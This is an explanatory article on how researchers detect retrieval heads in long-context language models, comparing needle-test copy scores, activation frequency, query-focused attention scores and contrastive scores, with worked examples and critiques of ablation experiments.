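# How Retrieval Heads Are Detected in Long-Context Language Models

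## Attention heads and the idea of a retrieval head

A retrieval head is a part of a language model that fetches information from far back in the model's input. Many models now accept inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens, longer than most novels. If a user pastes in a contract and asks about a clause on page 40, the model has to move the content of that clause to the point in the text where it is writing its answer. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, components called attention heads move this information, and one model contains hundreds or thousands of them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, proposed that a small minority of heads do most of this work and named them retrieval heads. Other researchers have since developed different ways to identify retrieval heads, and these methods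 do not always select the same ones.

### What an attention head does

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a family of open models, reports a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and an average of 3.94 characters of English per token. For each token, the model keeps a vector, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token, and each layer reads it and adds something to it.

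A layer has two parts, attention, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes information within one position (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the latest position with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores, called logits, determine how likely each token is to come next.

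*DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses this short text as an example: "The best fruit is orange. What is the best fruit? Orange." When the model has read up to the question mark, it has to predict the last word from the vector at that position. That vector began as a representation of a question mark, so information from the first sentence has to be added to it before the model can answer "Orange."

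Each head has four learned matrices for the job. One turns the vector at the question mark into a query, and another turns the vector at every position so far into a key. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the head's dimension *d*, and passes the results through a softmax, a function that makes them all positive and makes them sum to one. These are the attention weights. A third matrix turns the vector at each position into a value, and the head averages the values according to the weights. The fourth matrix, W_O, converts that average into a vector of the residual stream's size, and the head adds it to the stream at the question mark. With q for the query, and kⱼ and vⱼ for the key and value at position j:

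aⱼ = softmaxⱼ(q · kⱼ / √d)

output = W_O · Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

A head with nearly all its weight on "orange" therefore passes on little except the value from that position. Xiao and colleagues show such a head in a version of Llama-2-7B, where head 12 of layer 15 attends to the first "orange" while the model is inferring the second. On the same text, head 1 of layer 10 attends mainly to the opening tokens and the most recent ones.

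The heads of a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so each head's contribution can be studied separately. Elhage and colleagues also split each head into two circuits. The QK circuit, formed by the query and key matrices, determines where the head reads. The OV circuit, formed by the value and output matrices, determines what the head writes, given where it has read. They justify this split with a thought experiment in which they run the model once to record all the attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. The QK circuits have no effect on the second run.

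They worked this out on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. By layer 15 of a deep model, the vector at "orange" represents more than the word, because earlier layers have added information to it, perhaps including that this is the best fruit. That added information is what lets a query about the best fruit match the key at "orange". It also means that a head can read from one word and write something about another.

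Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, illustrate this with a context that mentions the Eiffel Tower and a question whose answer is a character, Yuki. Head A puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower", but its output does not affect the score of "Yuki". Head B puts a weight of only 0.08 on "Eiffel Tower" but raises the score of "Yuki" by 1.3. Ranking heads by attention would select head A. This problem mostly disappears when the answer is a word-for-word copy, as with the orange, because the token the head reads is also the token the model must output.

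### The KV cache and the number of heads

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and at every step each head compares a new query with the keys of all the earlier tokens. To avoid recomputing those keys and their values, the model stores them in the KV cache. In Llama-2-7B, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, because the model has 32 layers of 32 heads and each head stores a key and a value, each with 128 two-byte numbers. Wu and colleagues point out that 100,000 tokens take more than 50 GB.

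In Llama-2-7B, every query head has its own keys and values, which is called multi-head attention (MHA). In multi-query attention, all the query heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) proposed a compromise in *GQA*, called grouped-query attention. It divides the query heads into groups, and each group shares one key head and one value head, together called a KV head. They converted a large Google model, T5-XXL, to each design and compared speed and average scores on seven datasets. Multi-head attention scored 47.2 and took 1.51 seconds per sample, grouped-query attention with eight groups scored 47.1 and took 0.28 seconds, and multi-query attention scored 46.6 and took 0.24 seconds. Because scores fell so little, most developers switched, and *HydraHead* (2026) describes grouped-query attention as the predominant choice in modern large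 models.

Llama-3.1-8B, which is used in many retrieval-head experiments, is a typical case. *AQUA* (2025) reports that it has 32 layers, each with 32 query heads and 8 KV heads, so four query heads share each KV head. In total, the model has 1,024 query heads and 256 KV heads. Its cache per token is a quarter the size of Llama-2-7B's, but a million tokens still take at least 137 GB, according to Xiao and colleagues' figure for Llama-3-8B, which has the same layout.

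Five percent of this model's heads is thus about 51 query heads or about 13 KV heads. Most published percentages refer to query heads, but memory savings depend on KV heads. The 51 query heads might fit into 13 groups, or they might lie in 51 different groups, in which case preserving the full cache for each of them would mean keeping a fifth of the whole cache.

The softmax also complicates the search for retrieval heads. It makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head must put weight somewhere even when no token is useful. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that much of this weight lands on the first few tokens of the input, whatever they are, and named those tokens attention sinks. When they limited Llama-2-13B's cache to the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well,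 was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. With those first four tokens replaced by line breaks, it was 5.60, so the position of the tokens mattered far more than their meaning.

Heavy attention to a distant token does not by itself show that a head is retrieving, because nearly every head attends to the first token, even when the input is long and that token is very far away. The finding is also useful in practice, because a head that attends only to the sinks and to recent tokens does not need the rest of its cache. Attention restricted in this way is called streaming attention.

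### The needle test and the 2024 proposal

To observe a head retrieving information, an experimenter needs to know exactly what the model has to retrieve and where it is. The needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023, meets both needs. As described on its PyPI page, *Needle In A Haystack*, the experimenter puts a random fact (the needle) into a long text (the haystack), asks the model for it, and repeats this with needles at different depths and texts of different lengths. A common needle is the claim that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The test is no longer a useful benchmark, since leading models were already close to perfect on it in 2024. It remains convenient for experiments because the experimenter can put the needle anywhere and choose one that the model could not have known or guessed.

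Wu and colleagues ran the test on models from four families (Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral) and recorded where each head attended while the model repeated the needle, the passage it was asked to retrieve. They propose that a small set of heads performs a conditional copy, finding the requested passage wherever it lies in the context and copying its tokens to the output. The idea came partly from induction heads, a known kind of head that continues repeated patterns. They counted a head as retrieving when its most-attended token lay in the needle and was also the token the model was then producing, and they reported that fewer than 5% of heads did this often enough to qualify. According to them, retrieval heads are present in a base model before it is trained on long inputs, and the same heads still perform retrieval after fine-tuning.

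### Why anyone wants to find them

The original motive for studying retrieval heads was to explain why a model sometimes follows a document and sometimes ignores it. In failed needle tests, Wu and colleagues found that when the model invented an answer, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the initial token, the attention sink. When it returned the wrong passage, the heads were active but attended to the wrong sentence. A monitor could in principle use this difference to tell an invented answer from a misread one, but needle tests alone don't show that it would work reliably on ordinary documents.

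The other main reason to identify retrieval heads is to save memory. If only some heads ever use distant context, the rest can use streaming attention with a small, fixed-size cache. But a retrieval head wrongly given the small cache cannot recover details dropped from it, such as a clause on page 40 that a user asks about later.

Retrieval-head detection is also used in training and model design. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer ordinary instructions twice, once intact and once with its retrieval heads masked, and then trained it to prefer the intact model's answers. Its score on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, rose from 46.40 to 48.68 at 128,000 tokens. Masking the same number of randomly chosen other heads produced about a third of that gain, so the choice of heads mattered. It mattered less for Qwen3-8B, where masking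 random heads worked slightly better at that length. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) uses the copying criterion to compare architectures, and reports that models with fewer, wider heads have about as many retrieval heads as other models, so retrieval heads make up a larger share of their heads.

### Three meanings of "retrieval head"

Researchers have used the term "retrieval head" in three senses. In the fruit example, it could mean a head that attends to "orange" when the model needs it, a head that writes something that helps to produce "Orange", or a head without which the model gets the answer wrong. *DySCO* (2026), for instance, introduces retrieval heads by their copying behavior and then adopts a set chosen by how much attention passes from the question to the relevant context.

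Attention weights show directly whether a head looks at the right place, so this is the easiest property to establish, but they show nothing about the head's OV circuit. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) ranks heads of Qwen3-14B by their importance to a decision and compares those at the two ends of the ranking. The two groups were almost equally selective in what they read, even though their effects had opposite signs.

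Researchers have to examine a head's output to learn whether it writes the right content. They can project the output onto the vector of the correct answer token, as Gema and colleagues do, or train a small classifier to recover the information from the output. The two methods can disagree because a classifier may recover information that no later layer uses, while the projection can miss information that later layers still have to convert into an answer.

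Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, applied the classifier approach to four models that handle both images and text. Each model saw several pictures and a question about one of them. The researchers ranked the heads by attention to the right picture, and separately by how well a small trained retriever could identify that picture from the head's output. The two top-100 lists shared only 35 to 47 heads. Two random draws of 100 from roughly a thousand heads would share about ten, so where a head attends and what it writes are related, but far too loosely for one measure to replace the other.

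Researchers test whether a model fails without a head by ablation, which means disabling heads and measuring the damage. In Park and colleagues' experiments, disabling heads on both lists caused the most consistent damage. Heads on only one list were often hard to tell apart from random ones. A gentler intervention leaves the head running but lets it attend only to sinks and recent tokens. *DuoAttention*, by Xiao and colleagues, defines retrieval heads as those that significantly change the model's output when restricted in this way.

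Ablation comes closest to testing what most people want to know, but its results are easy to overinterpret. A model may need a head that never attends to the needle, because that head prepares the keys that other heads match against. Removing a head that does retrieve the needle may also have little effect if other heads can retrieve it too. Wu and colleagues found that after they masked the strongest heads, the remaining ones still retrieved part of the needle.

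Disabling heads that seem to serve one task can also harm others. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) disabled heads in the small model GPT-2 and found five whose removal hurt a copying task more than removing any of 1,000 randomly drawn sets of five. Removing them also hurt arithmetic, and in a larger rerun the extra harm to copying was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). The five heads matter to the model, but the experiment doesn't prove that they matter to copying in particular.

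A complementary experiment adds a head's output instead of removing it. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) takes a head's output from a run where the question asks for one fact and injects it into a run where the question asks for something else. If the first fact becomes a more probable answer, the head's output carried it.

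## Counting copied tokens in needle tests

Wu and colleagues' copying test requires only the attention weights and the model's answer. Later researchers have often started from this test, sometimes changing what it measures.

### Scoring one test

Each test has a question q, a needle k that answers it, and a haystack x. Wu and colleagues chose needles unrelated to the surrounding text and checked by hand that the model could not answer from what it had learned in training. The model answers by greedy decoding, always outputting its most probable next token.

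Call the token that the model generates at the current step w. A head copies w if it meets two conditions:

1. w is one of the needle's tokens.
2. The position with the head's highest attention weight lies inside the needle, and the token at that position is w.

The head's copy score for the test is the share of the needle that it copies in this way. If g_h is the set of tokens that head h copied,

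copy score of h = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

Wu and colleagues shortened this formula to |g_h| / |k| in the version they published at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference. The value is the same because that version limits g_h to tokens from the needle.

In this example, the needle is "The guard hid the brass key under the old stove", and each word counts as one token. The table shows what an imaginary head does while the model repeats the sentence.

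| Step | Model generates | Head's most-attended token | Copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | the first token of the input | no |
| 2 | guard | "guard" in the needle | yes |
| 3 | hid | "hid" in the needle | yes |
| 4 | the | "brass" in the needle | no |
| 5 | brass | "brass" in the needle | yes |
| 6 | key | "key" in the needle | yes |
| 7 | under | "under" in the haystack | no |
| 8 | the | "the" before "brass" in the needle | yes |
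| 9 | old | "old" in the needle | yes |
| 10 | stove | "stove" in the needle | yes |

The head copies seven of the needle's ten tokens, so it scores 0.7. The other three don't count because the head attends to the attention sink at step 1, to the wrong word in the needle at step 4, and to the correct word but outside the needle at step 7.

Step 8 counts even though the head attends to the other "the", because the second condition compares tokens, not their positions in the needle. The paper has no separate rule for repeated tokens. It calls g_h a set, and if that means a set of distinct tokens, "the" can count only once and even a perfect head would score 0.9 on this needle, rather than the 1 it would score if each position counted separately. The difference is small for ordinary sentences but would be larger for a needle that repeats many tokens.

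The model computes its attention weights before it writes w. When it is about to write "brass", the query comes from the "the" it has just written, so the head has to attend to the word after "the" in the needle. An induction head can do this without using the question, since the answer so far repeats the needle and the head only has to continue the pattern. The copy score therefore mixes two abilities, finding the needle and continuing to copy it. A head that found only the first word would score 0.1 here, while an induction head that took over from the second word could in principle score 0.9.

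The method takes fairly little compute. According to the documentation for Wu and colleagues' code, copied on Ecosyste.ms as *Retrieval Head*, FlashAttention, a fast implementation of attention, does not return the attention weights. The code needs those weights only while the model writes its answer, so it reads the long input with FlashAttention and then switches to ordinary attention. One 80 GB GPU can handle inputs of up to 50,000 tokens.

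### From 600 tests to a list of heads

Wu and colleagues prepared three sets of question, needle and haystack for each model. They ran each set at 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and placed the needle at 10 depths, from the start of the text to the end, for a total of 600 tests per model. They classified a head as a retrieval head if its average score over the tests was above 0.1.

The strongest heads score far above that threshold. In Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama-2-7B trained further on long texts, Ecosyste.ms lists head 19 of layer 16 first, with an average score of 0.94, about nine times the threshold. The next three heads average 0.92, 0.80 and 0.62, and the tenth averages 0.40.

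The 600 tests use only three needles, each placed 200 times, so a head that copied 31% of one needle and nothing from the other two would average just over 0.1 and qualify. Wu and colleagues checked for this kind of problem. In Mistral 7B, they increased the number of needles from 10 to 100 and report that the results did not change. In Llama-2-7B-80K, the ranking of the top heads fluctuated in the early tests and then settled for most of them. The code's documentation suggests stopping at 5,000 tokens to save time, on the ground that a few samples reliably find *some of the strongest* heads. I expect heads close to 0.1 to be the most sensitive to the choice of needle, and a stable top ten is not evidence that their scores are stable too.

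Neither version of the paper gives a rule for tests in which the model fails to find the needle. Gema and colleagues keep only tests with a ROUGE-1 recall above 0.5, meaning that the output contains more than half of the words in the correct answer, and they attribute this filter to Wu and colleagues. The original code requires a package for computing ROUGE, which is consistent with that attribution. The published averages therefore probably cover only successful tests.

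Excluding failed tests matters because a head can hardly score when the model gets the answer wrong. If the model writes "go to the beach", few of its tokens belong to the needle, whatever the heads attend to. Suppose a head copies 15% of the needle when the model succeeds and nothing when it fails, and the model succeeds in 60% of tests. The head averages 0.15 if the experimenter drops the failures and 0.09 otherwise. Without the filter, a model that does poorly on long inputs would seem to have fewer retrieval heads because it fails more often.

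### Activation frequency

An average score of 0.1 can describe two very different heads. In ten tests with a ten-token needle, one head might copy the whole needle once and nothing in the other nine tests, so its average is (1 + 9 × 0) / 10 = 0.1. Another might copy only one token in every test, scoring 0.1 each time, so its average is (10 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.1.

The 2025 version of the paper describes the cut-off as copying in at least 10% of the test cases. Every head above the cut-off fits this description, since a head can score at most 1 on each test. But a head can fit the description and still fall below the cut-off. For example, a head that copies one token out of ten in half of the tests averages only 0.05.

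To separate such cases, Wu and colleagues also report activation frequency, the share of tests in which a head copies at least one token. It is 0.1 for the first imaginary head and 1 for the second. They found 12 heads with an activation frequency of exactly 1 in Llama-2-7B-80K (the introduction to the 2024 version gives 13) and 36 in Yi-6B-200K. Other heads copied only particular phrases, such as "eating a sandwich" or "in Dolores Park".

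The tenth-ranked head in Llama-2-7B-80K has a copy score of 0.40, so at least two of the 12 always-active heads average about 0.40 or less. These heads copy at least one needle token in every test, but on average they miss more than half of the needle. Activation frequency is a lenient measure because copying one token counts as activation, and a longer needle gives a head more chances to copy one.

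### Comparing scores between models

Wu and colleagues tested whether related models have the same retrieval heads by correlating the scores of all heads in one model with those in another. The correlation was 0.84 between Llama-2-7B and its 80K version, 0.87 between Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version, and 0.91 between Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model that Mistral presumably built from a 7B one. Between models from different families, the correlations ranged from −0.022 to 0.044.

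The high correlations are good evidence that further training mostly leaves the retrieval heads in place, but they don't show that exactly the same heads score above 0.1 afterward. The paper calls the coefficients Spearman in one sentence and Pearson in the next. If they are Pearson coefficients, a few heads with very high scores could account for much of the agreement.

The correlations between families are much less informative because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head 19 of layer 16 in a Llama model has no particular counterpart in a Qwen model. Two families could have the same number of retrieval heads, working in exactly the same way, and the correlation would still be near zero.

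### Bayram's two faster variants

In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) needed a quicker detector to test whether rotary position embeddings (RoPE) hinder retrieval heads. RoPE is a common method of encoding each token's position by rotating queries and keys. Bayram compared Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B.

The needle is a sentence of the form "The secret passphrase is CODE", where CODE stands for five random letters and digits, and the haystack comes from public-domain books. Bayram used inputs of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, with the needle 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the way through. Models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so Bayram wrote the samples first and kept only those that fit every model's limits, which gave all four models identical questions. Bayram repeated the procedure with three random seeds.

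The main detector, which Bayram calls an argmax proxy, runs the model once per sample and examines the position where the answer begins. A head passes if its highest attention weight falls anywhere on the needle, with no token matching. Bayram averages over samples and keeps heads that score above 0.1. Wu and colleagues use the same threshold, but here it means that the head's top attention was on the needle in more than a tenth of the samples.

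A head that attends to "secret" or "passphrase" inside the needle would pass this test. It would fail the original one, because the model is about to write the first character of the code instead. Such a head may help the model locate the sentence without copying anything from it. The test can also miss a head that copies only the later characters, since it covers a single position. An advantage of testing only the first character is that an induction head can't use a partly written answer to find the next character.

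Bayram's second detector is a teacher-forced copy score. Teacher forcing means running a model once over a finished answer, which gives the attention weights at every position in it. Bayram then measures attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle. Like the original method, this covers the whole answer, but it doesn't require generating the answer token by token.

Bayram states that the argmax proxy is not the original metric. In OLMo-2-7B, its ranking of heads had a Spearman correlation of only 0.54 with the ranking by the teacher-forced score. The number of heads above the cut-off also varied with the set of input lengths, from 81 to 95 in OLMo-2-7B and from 58 to 64 in Qwen2.5-7B. Rounding was less of a problem. Bayram stored the models' weights in 8 bits to save memory, which could change the order of two positions with nearly equal attention, but a 16-bit run of OLMo-2-7B selected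 almost the same heads (86 in common out of 91 in either set). Masking the selected heads destroyed that model's recall, so the proxy finds heads that matter, though they may not be exactly the heads that copy.

### Scoring each token separately

All these scores average over many tests and produce one fixed list of heads per model. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, argue that such a list hides how much the active heads change from one token to the next. They keep Wu and colleagues' two conditions but give each head a score of 1 or 0 at every step, without dividing by the length of the needle. Their needle is "The magic word is" followed by a UUID, a long random identifier that no model can have seen in training.

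The researchers tested five models. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied at each step, with a standard deviation of almost 8, and 238 of the 1,024 heads copied at least once. They compared the heads active at each step with the 20 heads that scored highest on average, using Jaccard overlap, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. This overlap ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across the models. The overlap between the heads active at one step and the next was 0.28 to 0.51.

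These overlaps depend heavily on the sizes of the sets, which can make them look low. If 13 heads are active and the fixed list has 20, the overlap cannot exceed 13/20 = 0.65, even when every active head is on the list. With a fixed list of 100, the maximum is 0.13.

Lin and colleagues extended the list to 100 heads, and the overlap in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0.12. An overlap of this size implies that the list contains most of the active heads, although they took the fall as a sign that even a broader list misses most of them. The two sets together contain at least 100 heads, so an overlap of 0.1236 means that they share at least 12.36 heads on average, out of the 12.97 that are active. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to each model, assuming that both averages cover the same steps.

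| Model | Heads copying per step | Heads that ever copied | Overlap with top 20 | Overlap with top 100 | Active heads inside top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.12 | at least 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 0.10 | at least 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.18 | at least 89% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.06 | at least 98% |
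| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 0.06 | at least 98% |

The active heads change from token to token, but nearly all of them come from a fixed pool of 100. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 138 or more heads outside that pool account for at most 0.6 of the 13 heads active at a typical step. The top 50, about 5% of the model's heads, include at least four fifths of the active ones.

### Is the masking comparison fair?

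Lin and colleagues also claim that a fixed list cannot replace the heads active at a given step, and they support this with a masking experiment. At each step, they run the model normally, note which heads are copying, and discard the token it generates. Then they mask those heads and rerun the step to get the token that goes into the answer. For comparison, they mask either the top heads on the fixed list or random heads, matching the average number masked in the first condition. An answer counts as correct only if it contains the complete UUID.

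In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the heads that had just copied reduced accuracy to nearly zero across inputs of 5,000 to 50,000 tokens. Masking the fixed list of heads reduced accuracy only at some combinations of length and depth. A further test at 5,000 tokens masked increasing numbers of the active heads. Other heads began to copy in their place, including about five to seven from the fixed top 20 at the peak of this replacement, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were masked.

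The experiment fairly tests whether the heads copying a token matter for that token, and they clearly do. But its comparison with a fixed list is uneven, because the first condition masks every head just observed copying, while a fixed list of 13 includes some heads that are not copying at that step. Based on the overlap figures, the top 20 heads include roughly eight or nine of the 13 active at a typical step, so masking a fixed list of 13 leaves at least four or five active heads unmasked.

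The two conditions also mask the same number of heads only on average. At a step where 25 heads copy, the first condition masks all 25, while the fixed list masks 13. The model has the most spare heads at steps like this, so a mask of constant size should do the least harm there.

Exact matching magnifies differences in per-token accuracy, so a moderately less accurate model can look broken. If the UUID takes 20 tokens, a model that gets each token right with probability 0.99 reproduces the whole identifier 82% of the time, while a model with probability 0.90 does so only 12% of the time.

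A fairer experiment would match the number of masked heads at every step, or mask the whole top 50 or top 100 throughout. Another useful control would mask the heads that copied the *previous* token. If this did much less damage, that would show that the exact timing matters, not just the number of copying heads removed.

Lin and colleagues also found that a small neural network could identify the heads copying at a given step from the model's final hidden state, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.80 to 0.86. The hidden state also correlated strongly with the copying pattern one token later (0.93 for the strongest component). They read this as a sign of internal planning. But every needle in the test has the same form, so a hidden state that only reflects how far the answer has progressed might predict much of the pattern.

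The practical benefit of choosing heads afresh at each step is uncertain. In an experiment on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset where answers combine several facts, Lin and colleagues selected heads by their share of attention on the supporting facts instead of by copying. They then showed the model only the passages that five chosen heads attended to most. With Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the five heads afresh each time gave 45.6% exact matches, compared with 39.8% for five fixed heads, but the advantage shrank to 0.6 percentage points with ten heads. With Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed heads did better (42.8% against 38.4%), and in the other three models the difference was under two points.

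### What a copy count leaves out

Versions that require matching tokens fail when the model rephrases the needle. If the needle contains "eating" and the model writes "eat", no head can score for that word. A capital letter or a missing space can also turn the same word into a different token. When the answer shares no tokens with the needle, as in the Eiffel Tower example, every head scores zero.

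Wu and colleagues argue that their retrieval heads do more than copy, and report that the heads are also active in paraphrasing and question answering. That may well be true of the heads they found, but it doesn't help detect a head that takes part only in paraphrasing, because such a head never meets the two conditions.

The copy score also considers only the highest attention weight. A head with 0.40 of its attention on the sink and 0.35 on the correct token gets no credit, and sinks make this likely. A head that spreads its attention over several useful words also gets no credit unless the correct one gets the most attention. Yet a head with only 0.05 on the correct token gets full credit if no other position has more. The method in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve* (2025) instead adds up the attention on the whole relevant passage.

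Finally, the method doesn't measure what a head writes. It counts a head as copying "sandwich" if the head attended to that word and the model then produced it, even though other heads may have supplied the word. This is usually safe for word-for-word answers, but Gema and colleagues point to earlier work on copy-suppression heads, whose output makes the model *less* likely to repeat a token from the context. If such a head attends to "sandwich" but other heads still cause the model to produce the word, the method counts the suppression head as a retrieval head.

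## Scoring heads when the answer is not a literal copy

Many questions about a long document can't be answered by copying its text word for word. If a lease bans "domestic animals" and the tenant asks to keep a dog, the model should answer "no", which may not appear in the clause. A head that retrieved the clause would still get a copy score of zero. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to the copy score in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, and add that synthetic needles are a poor guide to how models retrieve information in realistic tasks.

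Researchers score these heads in two main ways. Some measure how much attention a head gives to the relevant passage as a whole. Others measure whether the head's output makes the correct answer more likely.

### Attention to the relevant passage

Zhang and colleagues call their measure QRscore, short for query-focused retrieval score. The model reads a set of documents and then a question, and the dataset marks which documents contain the relevant information (the gold documents). For each token of the question, they add up the head's attention to every token of the gold documents. Then they average over the question's tokens:

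QRscore of h = (1 / |q|) · Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from question token i to document token j, |q| is the number of question tokens, and j runs only over tokens in the gold documents. A head's final score is its average score over all examples.

Suppose the tenant's question is "Can I keep dogs", with one token per word, and a head gives the clause 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 of its attention as the model processes the four words in order. The head's QRscore is the average, (0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.2. The attention rises toward the end because the model processes each word using only the text up to that point, and "Can" alone doesn't show that the question is about dogs.

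This method requires only a label for the right documents, not a generated answer or a reference answer. But it measures attention while the model reads the question, not while it writes the answer, as the copy score does. A head that puts all its attention on the clause at the last of 20 question tokens, but none at the first 19, scores only 0.05. A head that becomes active only after the answer begins scores zero, however well it copies. The two methods could therefore select different heads even if every answer were a literal copy.

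Zhang and colleagues replaced needle tests with 70 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of chat assistants' long-term memory. Answering each question requires one fact from a long chat history, and the distractors are other real parts of that history.

They also computed QRscore on ordinary needle tests, which separates the effect of the new score from that of the new data. They then ranked LongMemEval passages by how much attention each method's top heads gave them and measured how many of the relevant passages this found. With Qwen2.5-7B, recall was 70.7% for heads chosen by copy score, 79.7% for heads chosen by QRscore on needle tests, and 83.2% for heads chosen by QRscore on LongMemEval, so most of the gain came from the score. With Llama-3.1-8B, the three figures were 81.5%, 83.4% and 85.6%, so the score and the data contributed about equally. The comparison somewhat favors QRscore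 because ranking passages by attention is close to what QRscore measures.

Different small samples seem to identify mostly the same heads. Zhang and colleagues drew three separate sets of 128 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. In Llama-3.1-8B, any two of the resulting top-64 lists shared 51 to 53 heads, so about a fifth of each list depended on the sample.

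Because QRscore doesn't compare tokens, it also works when the evidence isn't text. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) applies the same formula to inputs that mix text and images. In *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) hid a six-digit number in a long video, either as speech or as a banner on the screen, and asked models for "the secret number". A spoken digit has no text token that a copy test could match. In eight models that handle sound and video, 69% to 83% of the top 5% of heads were the same for the spoken and the displayed number. The overlap was smaller between spoken digits and pictures of natural scenes, which suggests that the kind of content the model has to find matters more than whether it arrives as sound or image.

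### Attention to the wrong passages

A high QRscore does not show that a head can tell the right passage from a similar one. A head might give 0.30 of its attention to the gold passage and 0.32 to a near-duplicate with the wrong answer. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, therefore score heads by comparing the gold passage with its rivals. They call the heads they select CoRe heads. Let s⁺ be a head's attention to the gold passage, calculated as in QRscore, and let sᵢ⁻ be its attention to wrong passage i. Then

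CoRe score of h = exp(s⁺/t) / [exp(s⁺/t) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ⁻/t)]

The score lies between 0 and 1. It rises with attention to the gold passage and falls with attention to the others. The temperature t sets how sharply the score responds to differences in attention between passages.

To detect the heads, Tran and colleagues used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, each with one gold passage and 49 hard negatives. The hard negatives are passages that a search model rated as similar to the question but that are not labeled as answering it. To avoid unlabeled correct answers, they dropped any passage that the search model rated closer to the question than the gold passage. They averaged each head's score over the questions and kept the top eight heads in each model, less than 1% of the total.

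The temperature t strongly affects how much the score penalizes wrong passages. Tran and colleagues set t to 0.001 for Mistral and Granite and to 0.1 for Llama and Qwen. The table applies both settings to two hypothetical heads. Head 1 attends more to the near-duplicate than to the gold passage. Head 2 does the reverse, but gives the gold passage less attention than head 1 does.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
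|---|---|---|
| Attention to the gold passage | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Attention to the closest rival | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Attention to each of the other 48 passages | 0 | 0 |
| QRscore | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| CoRe score, t = 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| CoRe score, t = 0.001 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At the lower temperature, a lead of 0.01 is enough to decide the score, so a head's average score is close to the share of questions on which the gold passage gets the most attention. At the higher temperature, head 1 still ranks first even though it attends most to the wrong passage. This is because each of the 48 passages that get no attention adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator, and one wrong passage with high attention adds little to such a large total.

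The contrastive score nevertheless improved results at both settings. Tran and colleagues used the selected heads to reorder search results on 15 datasets and measured nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant results are near the top. With Qwen3-4B, where t was 0.1, the average was 52.4 for the contrastive heads and 48.6 for heads chosen by QRscore on the same data. The gap was largest on Quora, where the task is to find duplicates of a question among many similar ones. The QRscore heads scored 61.0 there, all heads together scored 71.3, and the contrastive heads scored 81.2. The original search order scored 86.7, so all three made the results on this dataset worse.

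Simpler comparisons did less well. With Qwen3-4B, selecting heads by the difference between their attention to right and wrong passages gave an average of 49.8, and selecting them by the ratio gave 18.0. The ratio can be very large when a head gives almost no attention to the wrong passages, even if it gives very little to the right one.

A head may favor the gold passage regardless of the question, perhaps because an odd sentence stands out in its surroundings. Such a head would do well on both QRscore and the contrastive score. Wang and colleagues correct for this by running the model again on the same context with an uninformative question and subtracting the attention the passage receives in that run, which leaves only the attention that depends on the question.

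A model can answer incorrectly even when a head reliably finds the right passage. *DySCO* tests Qwen3-8B on tracing a path through a long list of connections, finding the next one at each step. As the list grew, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, heads chosen by QRscore still ranked the correct connection among the top 5%, but they gave it much less attention than they had in shorter lists.

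### What a head writes toward the answer

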